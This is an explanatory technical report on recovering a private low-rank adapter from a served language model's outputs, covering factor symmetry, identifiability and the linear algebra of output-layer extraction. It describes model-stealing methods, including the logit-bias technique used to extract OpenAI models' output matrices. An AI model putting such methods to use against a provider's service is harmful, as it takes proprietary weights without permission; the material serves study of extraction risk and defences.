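# Can a low-rank adapter inside a transformer be identified from the model's outputs?

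## What does it mean to recover an adapter, and why is the output layer the easy case?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning a large neural network, which means training an existing model a little further so that it does a particular job better. LoRA leaves the model's existing weights (the numbers in its matrices, which determine its behaviour) unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them, called an adapter. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models, and the reason is mostly cost. Only a few organisations can train a large language model from scratch, but some of them publish the weights, and a single user with a good graphics card can download such a base model and train an adapter for it.

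When a company adds an adapter to a public base model, nearly all of the product is public. The adapter is often one or two per cent of the total weights, and anyone can inspect the billions in the base. The company keeps the adapter on its servers and lets customers query the combined model. Whether a customer who also has the base can work out the adapter from the answers depends a great deal on where in the network the adapter sits. If it sits at the output layer, a page of linear algebra is enough to recover it.

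### From tokens to logits

The language models here are transformers, which work on tokens, the words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. A transformer first replaces each input token with a vector, called the token's embedding. A stack of blocks then processes these vectors (GPT-3 has 96 blocks). Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately.

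*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation as a running sum. Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as the embedding. Each layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input and adds its output back to the vector. The final vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and all the layers' outputs.

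A normalization step then rescales this vector to a standard length, and a final matrix, called the output or unembedding matrix, maps it to one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, written z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, the stream has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the output matrix has far more rows than columns.

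Multiplication by a matrix is linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their outputs. The nonlinear steps between a transformer's matrices include the softmax inside attention, the activation function in each feed-forward layer and the normalizations. None of these steps comes between the output matrix and the logits.

### What LoRA changes

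Take one matrix of the base, W0, with m rows and n columns. It turns an incoming vector h with n entries into a vector W0h with m entries. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, replace W0 with

W0 + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA.

Here ΔW is the update, and its factors are B, an m by r matrix, and A, an r by n matrix. The trainer picks r, which is small, and the constant α sets the scale. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. ΔW acts on h only through the r numbers in Ah, so the rank of ΔW is at most r. Training starts with random entries in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base, and it changes only A and B.

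A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size set by GPT-3's width, has about 151 million entries, while a pair of rank-4 factors for it has 98,304. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3's query and value matrices at rank 4, the storage needed for each task fell from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted versions then takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. This makes it practical to combine a public base with private adapters, since a provider can keep one copy of the base in memory and swap small files in and out. The provider can also add ΔW to W0 once and serve the merged matrix, which computes the same function with no extra delay.

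Each block of GPT-3 contains six large matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output projection) and two in the feed-forward layer. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and Li and colleagues note that later variants treat the choice of matrices as a design option. All six are inside the network, so an adapter on the output layer alone is not typical, though it is the simplest case to analyse.

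### The querier's position

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, call the person in this position a known-base auditor. (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods to which LoRA belongs.) The auditor has the exact base weights, the tokenizer and the code to run them, but has no access to the private weights, the private training data or the service's internal activations. The procedure is to send an input x to the service, run the same x through the base at home, and subtract:

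Δz(x) = adapted model's logits on x − base model's logits on x.

If the two bases are the same, everything in Δz comes from the adapter. But the service may run a quantized base (one with weights rounded to save memory) or a later revision, or it may put a hidden system prompt before every query. Each of these adds something to Δz that does not come from ΔW. Yao and colleagues built a detector for such mismatches, but it performed near chance, so an outsider cannot easily rule them out.

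Some services return scores for every token, some return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and many return only text. The algebra below assumes that the querier gets the full logits, which is the most informative case.

### What counts as recovery

The least demanding aim is a functional copy, a model that reproduces the target's behaviour whatever its own weights are. The usual method is to query the target and train another model on the answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, used it to copy fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early public language model. Their copies, like the targets, started from a public base, and random sequences of words were good enough as queries. Such copying can go far without recovering the target's weights. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of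 Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, transferred 96 per cent of a privately trained mathematics skill by training on the target's generated text.

Recovering the update ΔW means finding the actual change the adapter makes to the matrix. This is a stronger result than copying the model's behavior, because anyone who has ΔW can add it to the base to get an exact functional copy, but even a perfect copy does not reveal ΔW if another update would produce the same outputs. Anyone who has ΔW can also combine it with other adapters, which a separately trained imitation does not allow.

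No interface allows the further step of recovering the factors B and A, because the outputs depend only on their product. For any invertible r by r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A have the same product as B and A. Yao and colleagues leave the factors out of their list of attack goals for this reason. This omission loses little, since every such pair gives the same model. In this report, recovering an adapter therefore means recovering ΔW.

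### Identifiability and estimation

A quantity is identifiable if the model's input-output function determines it uniquely, so that exact answers to unlimited queries would leave only one possible value. Estimation means approximating that value from a limited number of rounded answers. An adapter may be identifiable but still too difficult to estimate in practice. If it is not identifiable, even unlimited queries and perfect precision cannot determine it uniquely.

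For cases in between, statisticians use the identified set, which contains all values compatible with the observations. Nie and colleagues apply this idea to a service that returns only the K highest logits. They calculate how far apart two complete probability distributions can be when both fit those logits, using total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on mathematics, with K = 20, this maximum distance averaged 0.908. It fell to 0.176 when the service returned normalized log-probabilities, because these reveal the hidden tokens' total probability.

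Having the base model narrows the set further, but only if we assume that fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than some fixed amount. The querier cannot test this assumption for tokens whose scores stay hidden. In the paper's experiments, it worked for mild fine-tuning but failed for aggressive fine-tuning.

### When only the output matrix changes

Suppose now that the adapter changes the output matrix and nothing else. Then m is the size of the vocabulary and n the width of the residual stream, and every layer below the adapted matrix is the public one. The vector h(x) that enters the output matrix is therefore the same in both models, and the querier can compute it by running the base. The base returns W0h(x), the service returns (W0 + ΔW)h(x), and the difference is

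Δz(x) = ΔW h(x).

This equation holds exactly, however large the adapter is. We get the left side from the queries and h(x) from the base model, so ΔW is the only unknown, and the equation is linear in it.

To solve it, take N inputs, set their hidden vectors side by side as the columns of an n by N matrix H, and set the corresponding output differences side by side as the columns of an m by N matrix D. Then D = ΔW H. If the hidden vectors include n that are linearly independent, the querier can keep just those, so that H becomes square and invertible, and

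ΔW = D H⁻¹.

With more than n inputs, a least-squares fit also works and averages out some of the rounding error. The querier doesn't need to know r or α in advance. D has the same rank as ΔW, because multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change rank. This is textbook linear algebra rather than a published theorem about adapters.

For example, suppose the hidden width is 2, the vocabulary has 3 tokens, and the secret update ΔW has rank 1, with B the column (1, −2, 0), A the row (2, 1) and α/r equal to 1. The rows of ΔW are then (2, 1), (−4, −2) and (0, 0). The querier finds two inputs whose hidden vectors, computed with the base model, are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The output differences for these inputs are (3, −6, 0) and (1, −2, 0). The first is three times the second, so the rank is 1. Adding them gives ΔW's response to (2, 0), which is (4, −8, 0), so the first column of ΔW is (2, −4,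 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives the response to (0, 2), which is (2, −4, 0), so the second column is (1, −2, 0). The querier now knows all of ΔW but not its factors, since B = (2, −4, 0) and A = (1, ½) give the same product.

The same example shows how estimation can go wrong. Suppose the second input instead has the hidden vector (1, 0.99), which is almost parallel to the first. The true difference is now (2.99, −5.98, 0), and a service that rounds to one decimal place returns (3.0, −6.0, 0), the same answer as for the first input. The querier concludes that the second entry of h has no effect and reconstructs an update with rows (3, 0), (−6, 0) and (0, 0), which has the right rank but the wrong weights. Exact answers would have let the querier recover the update from these two inputs, because their hidden vectors are linearly independent.

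A low rank does not reduce the number of inputs needed. After the single input (1, 1), the true update and the false one just described both fit the observed output, and both have rank 1. In general the querier needs n independent hidden vectors, because A can act on any direction of h, and its effect on an untried direction stays unknown.

Low rank does reduce the number of logits that must be read per input. The full difference vectors for r inputs in general position give every direction in which ΔW can change the logits. For each further input, the differences at r well-chosen tokens then determine the rest of the vector. This takes rm logit values for the first r inputs and r(n − r) for the others, or r(m + n − r) in all, which is also the number of free parameters in an m by n matrix of rank r. For a matrix the size of Llama 3 8B's output layer and an adapter of rank 16, that is about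 2.1 million logit values, compared with 525 million for reading every logit on all n inputs.

The nearest published result is in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021). The paper's targets were text classifiers with a public BERT encoder, which turns the text into a vector, and a private linear layer on top. The attack solved for the whole private layer, whereas an adapter would be a change to a public one, but the equations are the same once the known part W0h is subtracted. The private layer also had a constant term, which raises the minimum number of inputs from n to n + 1. With the encoder frozen during training, 769 queries on a 768-wide model gave a copy that agreed with the target on every test input of a two-class sentiment task. A three-class task needed about twice as many queries as the width. Ordinary text works for the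 queries because the attacker needs to know the hidden vectors but not choose them, and ordinary text supplies independent ones.

They also dealt with services that return log-probabilities instead of logits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so neither does adding a matrix with identical rows to the output weights. ΔW can therefore be recovered only up to the addition of such a matrix. The copy still gives the same probabilities, but the querier may infer a rank that is off by one.

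### When the whole last layer is secret

The best-known result on output layers concerns a harder case, in which the base model is not public. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted information about the last layer of commercial models from ordinary query access. If W is the secret output matrix and H again holds the hidden vectors for many prompts, the logit vectors are the columns of WH. Each may have 100,000 entries, but they all lie in a subspace of dimension n, the hidden width. Once the number of prompts passes n, each new logit vector is a linear combination of earlier ones.

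The method estimates n from the singular values of the matrix of logits. Each singular value measures how far the data extend in one independent direction, and it is zero for a direction the data do not use. Rounding turns these zeros into small positive numbers, so the method estimates n as the position of the largest drop, measured as a ratio, between consecutive singular values. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose true width is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was within one of the true width.

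GPT-2 Small was the exception, with 757 dimensions recovered against a nominal 768. The gap came from the model itself, whose final hidden vectors occupied only 757 directions across 10,000 queries at the default precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were far weaker than the rest. For an adapter on such a model, the part of ΔW that acts on these weak directions would be identifiable from exact logits but nearly impossible to estimate in practice.

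The singular value decomposition also yields the output matrix, but only up to multiplication by an unknown n by n matrix G, because WH equals (WG)(G⁻¹H) and a querier who knows neither W nor H cannot tell the two products apart. With a public base, the querier knows H, so this ambiguity disappears. The base model therefore provides both the weights to subtract and the coordinates in which to write the update.

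No service returned complete logit vectors, so Carlini and colleagues had to assemble them. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias to four tokens puts them in the top five with a fixed reference token, which reveals their logits relative to the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives the full vector up to a constant. They recovered the entire output matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to the matrix G, for under $20, and OpenAI confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response.

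### The attack's standing since 2024

The mathematics still holds, but providers now give out less of the data it needs. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that in late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave out log-probabilities, and then only for a handful of models and through workarounds. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes such access as increasingly rare. It also reports that hiding the probabilities is not a complete defence, because the full ranking of the vocabulary by probability is enough to steal the last layer approximately. A provider can block this by returning only a sufficiently short list of top tokens.

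The 2025 paper also estimated the cost of a sharper version of the original attack. The final normalization places the hidden vectors on a sphere, and the output matrix stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid reduces the unknown G to a rotation, which cannot be determined from further logits. Finding the subspace takes a number of output vectors proportional to n, but fitting the ellipsoid takes a number proportional to n². For gpt-3.5-turbo, the paper estimated that the queries would cost more than $150,000. Computing time grows as the sixth power of n, and the paper's extrapolation to a model with 70 billion parameters, which it advises treating with caution, ran to thousands of years. The ellipsoid is therefore identifiable from exact logits but impractical to estimate for large models.

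Noise affects the recovery of rank and weights differently. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added increasing random noise to the logits of a toy model of width 64. The method found the correct width at every noise level, even when the noise was as large as the logits' own scale, but the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. At least at the output layer, coarse outputs may therefore be enough to recover a structure's size even when they are too imprecise to recover its contents accurately.

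All of this concerns one layer. Older methods recovered the internal weights of small networks that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They work by nudging the input and measuring how the output changes. Carlini and colleagues give five reasons why these methods do not carry over to production language models. The models accept only discrete tokens, so their input can't be nudged. They use other activation functions, and they contain attention, normalization and residual connections, which the methods cannot handle. They are also orders of magnitude larger, and their interfaces return numbers of limited precision. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond a single layer and invited others to look for one. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) has since shown how to recover the parameters of a single attention head exactly, but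 for a one-layer model that can be queried directly.

A public base model weakens some of these obstacles. Anyone can compute directly how a small internal change affects the base model, without going through the token interface. The only unknowns are the adapter's parameters, instead of the whole model's. Attention, normalization and limited precision are still obstacles.

### What changes inside the network

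Move the adapter from the output matrix to a matrix in some intermediate layer, and leave everything else as in the base. Part of the easy case survives. Nothing below the adapted matrix has changed, so the querier can still compute the vector h that enters it, and the adapter still adds exactly ΔW h to what comes out. But the querier no longer observes ΔW h. The later layers transform it first. If F stands for everything between the matrix's output and the logits, then for a single position

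Δz = F(W0h + ΔW h) − F(W0h).

The later layers are public too, so the querier can evaluate F on any input. But F is nonlinear and may turn different internal changes into the same change in the logits. For a small update, the querier can approximate F to first order with its Jacobian J, which gives Δz ≈ J ΔW h and makes the problem linear again. Longer inputs are harder to handle because a transformer applies the same matrix at every token position and later attention layers mix the positions. The logits after the last token may therefore depend on ΔW times many different vectors.

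To see what a loss inside F would mean, suppose the 3 by 2 matrix from the two-dimensional example sits in the middle of a network, and the later layers respond only to the sum of its first two outputs. The two queries with hidden vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) then produce −3 and −1, from which the querier can deduce only that the first two rows of ΔW add up to (−2, −1). Those rows could be (2, 1) and (−4, −2), or (0, 0) and (−2, −1). Further queries can't determine which pair is correct, because they reveal only the same sum.

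If the adapter changes earlier layers as well, the querier no longer knows h either. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested a version of this by training the encoder along with the final layer, while the attack still used hidden vectors from the public encoder. Agreement with the target was perfect when the encoder was frozen, but dropped to 83 per cent on the sentiment task and 44 per cent on the three-class task, where guessing gives about 33 per cent. Those runs trained every encoder weight at the same learning rate as the final layer, which is a heavier change than most adapters make. Agreement fell gradually as the encoder's learning rate rose.

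## Which different adapters give exactly the same outputs?

Suppose that the adapter changes a single matrix and that the querier knows everything else about the model, including the base weights and which matrix the adapter changes. The querier can send any input and gets exact logits back. Two different adapters can still give identical outputs, for either of two reasons. First, their factors may have the same product, in which case they are the same update stored in two ways. The querier loses nothing of value by not knowing which factors were used, and a little algebra shows exactly which factors share a product. Second, their updates may differ, but only in parts that never affect the logits. The querier can't learn those parts from the outputs, and how much of the update this leaves undetermined depends on the architecture.

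### One update, many factors

As noted earlier, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A leaves the product unchanged for any invertible r by r matrix G:

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA,

so ΔW stays the same. Papers on LoRA call this factor symmetry GL(r) symmetry, after the mathematical name for the set of invertible r by r matrices, or gauge freedom. It is older than LoRA. Li and colleagues point out that LoRA's factors are an instance of Burer–Monteiro factorization, a technique from signal processing that searches for a low-rank matrix by adjusting two thin ones, and the ambiguity comes with the technique.

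The simplest case is scaling, where G is a number c times the identity matrix, which multiplies B by c and divides A by c. In the earlier rank-1 example, scaling by c = 2 turns the first pair of factors, B = (1, −2, 0) and A = (2, 1), into the second, B = (2, −4, 0) and A = (1, ½).

Rotation needs a rank of at least 2. Here G is orthogonal, so its inverse is its transpose and it turns vectors without stretching them. Let α/r be 1, and take a 3 by 3 update whose first two diagonal entries are 3 and 1, with zeros everywhere else. It can be stored as a B with columns (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and an A with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Let G have rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. The columns of B become (1.8, 0.8, 0) and (−2.4, 0.6, 0), and the rows of A become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Both factors have changed, but their product is the same. Its top left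 entry is 1.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8 = 3, the entry beside it is 1.8 × 0.8 − 2.4 × 0.6 = 0, and the other entries also match the original update.

Rescaling the factors can also offset a change in the constant α/r. An adapter with r = 16 and α = 32 multiplies BA by 2. Halving α to 16 and doubling every entry of B, with r and A unchanged, gives exactly the same outputs. The outputs therefore can't reveal α, although the choice of α affects how an adapter trains, as Kim notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026).

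### Counting what the outputs can determine

Kim proves that two pairs of full-rank factors give the same product only if factor symmetry relates them. Full rank means that the r columns of B are linearly independent, and so are the r rows of A. Suppose that BA = B′A′, with all four factors of full rank. The columns of B and the columns of B′ are then both bases of the product's column space, so B′ = BG for exactly one invertible matrix G. Substituting this gives BA = BGA′. Since the columns of B are independent, B cancels, which leaves A = GA′, or A′ = G⁻¹A. ΔW therefore determines its full-rank factors up to the choice of G.

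The factors hold r(m + n) numbers. Nobody can determine the r² entries of G, which leaves r(m + n − r) numbers that exact outputs could in principle determine. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the adapter file has 131,072 numbers. Of these, 256 (about 0.2 per cent) are arbitrary because of factor symmetry, and the other 130,816 are determinable.

The same count follows from small changes to the factors. *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an optimizer for low-rank training, uses the fact that small changes dB and dA change the product by (dB)A + B(dA), to first order. If the factors have full rank, the two terms cancel only when dB = BX and dA = −XA for some r by r matrix X, so there are again r² free numbers.

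The determinable part includes the column space and row space of ΔW. The column space consists of the directions in which the adapter can change the matrix's output. The row space consists of the directions of h to which the adapter responds, so ΔW h = 0 for any h perpendicular to it.

| Part of the adapter | Formula | m = n = 4,096, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Column space of ΔW | r(m − r) | 65,280 |
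| Row space of ΔW | r(n − r) | 65,280 |
| How ΔW maps its row space onto its column space | r² | 256 |
| Arbitrary choice of G | r² | 256 |
| Total stored | r(m + n) | 131,072 |

Nearly everything there is to learn about the adapter is in the two spaces.

If the trained update has a lower actual rank than the nominal r, the factors can vary even more. When a column of B is zero, the matching row of A can contain any values. For an update of actual rank s, the number of determinable parameters is s(m + n − s), or 65,472 for a nominally rank-16 adapter of the size above whose update has rank 8.

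### A standard form for the update

Comparing a recovered adapter with the true one requires a description that doesn't depend on G. As *GPart* (2026), a paper on an alternative to LoRA, puts it, a quantity that changes when someone refactors the adapter is a property of the representation and not of the adapter. The singular value decomposition gives a description without this fault. It writes

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

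where the u vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the v vectors are too, and the singular values σ run from largest to smallest. Each term measures how far h points along v, multiplies that by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. In the 3 by 3 example, the singular values are 3 and 1, with u₁ and v₁ both equal to (1, 0, 0) and u₂ and v₂ both equal to (0, 1, 0).

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) compute this form without building the full matrix. They factor B into a matrix with perpendicular unit columns times a small r by r matrix, do the same with the transpose of A, and multiply the two small matrices. The singular value decomposition of that r by r product then gives the decomposition of ΔW. For the 4,096 by 4,096 case at rank 16, this takes on the order of 2 million operations instead of 268 million. They also prove that every choice of G gives the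 same result, once a convention fixes the order and signs of the singular vectors.

The signs need a convention because reversing both u and v in a term leaves the term unchanged. If all the singular values differ, the signs are the only choice left, and *GPart* notes that exact ties almost never occur in a fully trained adapter. A tie would also allow the tied singular vectors to be rotated. If the example had 3 and 3 on its diagonal instead of 3 and 1, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) would work as singular vectors just as well as the original pair. Near-ties matter more in practice, because a small error in the estimate of ΔW can then rotate the individual vectors by a large angle while barely moving the plane they span.

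The singular values alone contain much less information than the whole decomposition. A querier who has recovered only the singular values knows 16 of the 130,816 determinable numbers. *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) observes that reversing the sign of one factor leaves every singular value unchanged but can ruin the fine-tuned model, because it also reverses the sign of the adapter's update.

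The column and row spaces also have descriptions that don't depend on G. With full-rank factors, these are the projectors

P_B = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ and P_A = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A.

P_B keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the column space, and P_A does the same for the row space. Cesista and colleagues prove that refactoring changes neither of them. In P_B, for instance, replacing B with BG introduces G and its transpose on the outside and their inverses in the middle, and these cancel. In the rank-1 example, B = (1, −2, 0) gives a projector with rows (0.2, −0.4, 0), (−0.4, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0). B = (2, −4, 0) gives the same projector, because the entries are four times as large before the division but are divided by 20 instead of 5. Projectors are therefore a sound way to score a partial recovery, such as one that gets the column space right and the singular values wrong.

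### Stored components have no importance of their own

If an adapter is split into r components, each made of one column of B and one row of A, the ranking of those components by importance can change between factorizations that give the same model. Methods that prune adapters or allocate rank between layers rely on something like this ranking. The 3 by 3 example shows the problem, with size measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the original factors, deleting the first component changes ΔW by 3 and deleting the second changes it by 1, so the first looks more important. After the rotation, which leaves the model unchanged, deleting the first changes ΔW by about 1.97 and deleting the second by about 2.47, so the second looks more important.

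Kim shows that for an update of rank 2 or more, G can be chosen so that deleting a given component changes ΔW by any amount at or above ΔW's smallest nonzero singular value. In the example, if G has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), both components have a size of about 30, and they almost cancel to leave an update whose singular values are still 3 and 1. This problem does not arise if G only rescales or reorders the components, but any other G mixes them. Kim also refactored six trained adapters on two small language models and found that importance rankings and decisions about which components to drop could change even though the logits did not.

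Some training methods do give the components a meaning. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds learned random noise to each component during training, with one noise level per component. Training then settles on particular components, because a general mixture of them no longer fits this scheme. When ranked by noise level, the components followed the order of the singular values much more closely than a random ranking did. If the provider then serves the average adapter, its outputs still depend only on the product ΔW, so the special choice of factors doesn't help a querier. An exception would be a service that draws fresh noise for its answers, which the method allows. The spread of the answers would then depend on more than ΔW.

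### Inputs that never occur

So far, two adapters have counted as different only if their updates differ. But queries test ΔW only on the vectors h that the layers below feed into the matrix. Let S be the space spanned by every h that some input can produce. If S is smaller than the full n-dimensional space, the querier can learn at most how ΔW acts on S. Adding to ΔW a matrix that maps all of S to zero leaves every output unchanged.

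Suppose every possible input in the rank-1 example produces a multiple of (1, 1). Then the false update from the earlier rounding example, with rows (3, 0), (−6, 0) and (0, 0), gives the same outputs as the true update on every query, so even exact logits can't rule it out.

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) covers the extreme case. If the inputs span no more than r dimensions, almost any randomly chosen A can be paired with some B to match the trained adapter's outputs exactly. Each input can be written as FN, where F is a fixed n by r matrix and N holds r numbers that vary. The trained adapter then outputs BAFN. If a random matrix Q replaces A and QF is invertible, replacing B with BAF(QF)⁻¹ gives the same output. Almost any row space for A is therefore consistent with the outputs.

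They used the argument to explain why training B matters more than training A. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a text model, on four different tasks from the same initial A, the trained A matrices were similar. When the initial A differed, the trained matrices were dissimilar even on the same task. In adapters like these, the row space mostly reflects the provider's random initialization, so a querier whose inputs reach it can identify it without learning much about the training data.

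Knowing that the update has low rank can reduce the number of unknowns left by unreachable directions. Without any assumption about rank, each missing dimension of S leaves a column of m unknown numbers. If the querier knows the update has rank r and finds that its action on S also has rank r, the unknown column must lie in the column space already found, which leaves only r unknowns. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 16 numbers per missing direction instead of 4,096. If part of the adapter acts only on unreachable directions, its action on S has a lower rank, and knowing r rules out fewer possibilities.

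A direction that the querier hasn't tried is not necessarily unreachable. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls a change of weights a data-dependent symmetry if it preserves the outputs on some inputs but not on all. More varied queries can expose such a change if the service accepts them. A service that wraps every query in a fixed template narrows S, so a direction that is reachable in the bare model may become unreachable.

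The undetermined part of ΔW doesn't matter to someone who only runs the adapted model on the same kind of input, because it has no effect there. It can matter to someone who combines the recovered update with another adapter in an earlier layer. That adapter may move h outside S, and two updates that were equivalent on S can then give different outputs.

### Changes that later layers discard

Information can also be lost between the matrix and the logits. The earlier example, in which later layers respond only to the sum of two outputs, was artificial, but real architectures also lose some directions exactly. In GPT-2, every layer and the final output matrix read the residual stream through a normalization step that subtracts the average of a vector's entries before rescaling it. If an adapted matrix adds its output to the stream, as the output projection of an attention layer does, then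 adding the same number to every entry of that output has no effect on anything later. A querier can therefore determine ΔW only up to adding the same row vector to each of its rows. This leaves n numbers unknown, or r if the rank r is known and ΔW still has rank r after the average of each column is subtracted. Llama models don't have this ambiguity because their normalization doesn't subtract the average.

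In GPT-2, different adapters on an attention layer's key matrix can give exactly the same outputs. Each position compares its query vector with the key vectors of the positions it can attend to, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. The keys are computed from a vector h, which is normalized so that its entries add up to zero and then given a learned gain and shift. There is therefore a fixed, nonzero row vector w for which wh has the same value for every possible h. For any column vector c, the rank-1 adapter cw adds the same vector to every key. This changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, and the softmax removes the change. An adapter of this form therefore has no effect on the outputs, however large it is. The argument fails for models such as Llama that rotate each key according to its position, because the added vector then differs from one position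 to the next.

Activation functions can also discard changes. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU neuron whose input weight is zero. It outputs zero on every input whether its constant term is 0 or −1. By the same reasoning, an adapter's change to a neuron's incoming weights has no effect on the model's outputs if the neuron is off for every input both before and after the change.

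A nonlinear network usually hides a change to its weights only for some inputs. A ReLU neuron that is off for one sentence is usually on for another, where the change can then affect the output. An update is undetectable only if it leaves the logits unchanged for every input.

### What the public base fixes

Recovering a whole unknown network involves far more ambiguity than this. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. Zhao and colleagues catalogue many such freedoms. With ReLU, you can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive factor if you divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. In a standard attention head, you can multiply the query weights by an invertible matrix and compensate with its inverse in the key weights. A similar exchange is possible between the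 value weights and the output projection. You can also swap whole heads. At best, you can recover an unknown network's weights up to changes like these.

Each of these changes requires changing at least two matrices together, which isn't possible when the adapter changes only one matrix and the rest are public and frozen. For example, swapping two rows of a feed-forward layer's first matrix would normally change the outputs, because the second matrix's columns would stay in the old order. Likewise, doubling the query weights doubles the attention scores if the key weights stay fixed. When adapters change both matrices in such a pair, some of these output-preserving changes can become possible again.

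The public base therefore gives ΔW a fixed set of coordinates. Putterman and colleagues note that a trained adapter's factors have an internal symmetry, but the rows and columns of their product generally can't be reordered as they can in an ordinary network. They connect this with the fact that simple methods such as averaging work well for merging models fine-tuned from the same base, whereas the arbitrary order of neurons interferes with merging models trained separately from scratch. Each entry of ΔW refers to a particular input and output of a matrix that anyone can inspect, so it makes sense to try to identify ΔW itself and not just some equivalent of it.

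### Refactoring does not hide an adapter

A provider can't protect an adapter from someone who sees only outputs by choosing a random G and serving BG and G⁻¹A. The new factors give the same update as B and A, so the model gives the same answer to every query, and any method that works from the answers reaches the same conclusion. If the provider merges ΔW into the base weights before serving, the computation doesn't use the factors at all. In their criteria for defences, Yao and colleagues count an output-preserving transformation as ineffective if what leaks stays the same.

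The outputs are exactly equal only in exact arithmetic, because computers round and a different G leads to slightly different rounding. In one of Kim's tests, which rescaled attention weights in a small classifier by factors between 0.159 and 4.53, the largest change in any logit was under 0.00001 and no prediction changed. A much more extreme G would cause larger errors, but any protection would come from making the outputs less accurate, which a provider can do more simply by rounding them.

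Refactoring offers little protection even against someone who has stolen the adapter file, because one quick calculation puts the adapter into standard form and removes any G the provider applied. Refactoring can still confuse software that works on the raw factors. Han and colleagues trained classifiers to infer, from an adapter's weights alone, what kind of images its training data contained. On adapters trained on photographs of celebrities, a plain neural network given the raw factors scored 7.7 per cent on macro-F1, an accuracy measure. Their own classifier, which first puts the adapter into standard form, scored 50.4, and an earlier design that handles the symmetry inside the network scored 48.6. On adapters trained on text labelled with emotions, no method scored above 5.7.

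## What can be solved if the adapter's effect is treated as linear?

When an adapter makes only a small change ΔW to a matrix inside the network, its effect on the logits is roughly linear in ΔW. The querier can then set up linear equations for ΔW, computing all the coefficients from the public base model and the right-hand sides from the service's answers. Because ΔW has low rank, solving for it may take far fewer equations than it has entries. Mathematicians have studied such systems for about two decades, but their best guarantees are for coefficients drawn at random. Here the coefficients come from a trained network, so the querier has to check some properties that the theorems guarantee only for random coefficients.

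### From a prompt to linear equations

Suppose the adapter changes one matrix, the prompt x has T tokens, and the service returns the logits that follow the last token. At position t, the vector h_t enters the adapted matrix, which outputs u_t + ΔW h_t, where u_t = W0h_t is the base matrix's output. F again stands for the later layers, but it now takes the outputs at all T positions. The output difference is therefore

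Δz(x) = F(u_1 + ΔW h_1, …, u_T + ΔW h_T) − F(u_1, …, u_T).

Now let J_t be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to u_t. Its entry in row i and column k is the rate at which logit i changes as entry k of u_t changes, with everything evaluated in the base model. To first order, the effects of the T small changes add up:

Δz(x) ≈ Σ_t J_t(x) ΔW h_t(x).

This linearization omits terms of second and higher order in ΔW; a later section covers their size. J_t and h_t come from running the base model on x, so ΔW is the only unknown on the right-hand side.

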